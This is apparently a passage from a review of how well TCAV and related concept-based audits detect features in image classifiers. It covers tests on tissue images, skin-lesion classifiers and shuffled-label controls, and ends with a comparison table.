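TCAV raised no false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' test, but it did in others. For example, it flagged an irrelevant colour in Schrouff and colleagues' test with drawings of bars. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tested colour concepts for the class "apron" and texture concepts for "great white shark", which they expected to be irrelevant. The TCAV significance test flagged all of these concepts. A stricter test, which compares each concept with vectors learned from shuffled concept labels, flagged none after correction for multiple testing. But the researchers chose the pairs by intuition, and an ImageNet network might well use colour to recognise an apron, so the TCAV test's true false-alarm rate could be lower than 100%.

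A finding by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues helps explain such errors. Logistic regression perfectly separated the training pictures for all 148 of their concepts, because an activation has far more entries than there were pictures. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025, *Concept Activation Vectors*) also showed that TCAV scores can be manipulated through the choice of comparison data.

Pfau and colleagues also planted a faint cue by raising the contrast of tissue images that contained cancer. They changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the prediction moved. TCAV's sensitivities put pairs of images in the right order 45% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers moved each activation a fixed distance along the same kind of vector instead of using the gradient, the figure rose to 92%. The test compares images rather than concepts, which TCAV was not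 designed to do, but it shows that a gradient can fail even for a barely visible change.

In the most recent test, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026), Rahman, Islam and colleagues trained control networks to detect a single feature of skin lesions, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. That feature should therefore rank first.

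One of their first controls was misleading because the groups it compared differed more in another cue than in the planted one. They trained a network to detect a blue-white veil using the quarter of images with the highest veil scores and the quarter with the lowest. The veil is so rare that the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but they differed by 1.22 in blood vessels. TCAV still ranked the veil first, probably because its concept images were chosen using the same scores and had the same bias.

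The researchers then built 16 controls from pairs of images that differed in one feature and closely matched in the other six. TCAV passed if the right feature ranked first, with a significant score, in at least six of eight combinations of layer and image set. It passed for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks and none of the four vision transformers. It may have failed on the transformers because this kind classifies from a single position after the last block, while the researchers learned the concept vectors from an average over all positions. They also ran a widely used software version of TCAV with default settings on three of the controls, and it failed on all three. About 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, mostly because it used the last layer.

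Because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities, it can also give large scores to a network that has learned nothing about melanoma. Rahman and colleagues trained such a network on shuffled labels. Its largest TCAV effect was 83% of the typical largest effect in real melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit they had set in advance.

Rahman and colleagues' own method uses a diffusion model to generate images with more or less of a feature, and measures the change in the logit. It identified the right feature in all 16 matched controls. But the edits also changed other features. Increasing pigmentation raised the veil score by 7.2 standard deviations and the pigmentation score by only 3.2. The method also raised false alarms. On 18 networks trained on shuffled labels, 13% of its tests were positive and significant. An auditor who can retrain the classifier on shuffled labels could use the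 same check to find how large a score must be to be meaningful.

The table compares the main tests of gradient-based concept scores.

| Setting | Source of the truth | Found | Missed or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs and dog breeds, Adebayo and colleagues | Planted signals, confirmed by adding them to other images | Tag and stripes, if on the list | Blur, and any signal not on the list |
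| Cats and dogs with captions, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili | Captions that always matched the animal in training | None | Positive derivative for "cat" caption and dog class on every image |
| Tissue images, Pfau and colleagues | Planted contrast, measured by changing it | None | Order of images no better than chance |
| Drawings and a multimodal model, Janizek and colleagues | Planted features, measured by intervention | Six of eight feature pairs | Both position pairs |
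| Skin lesions, Rahman and colleagues | Networks trained to detect one feature | The right feature in 11 of 16 control networks | All four vision transformers and one convolutional network, and a false alarm on shuffled labels |
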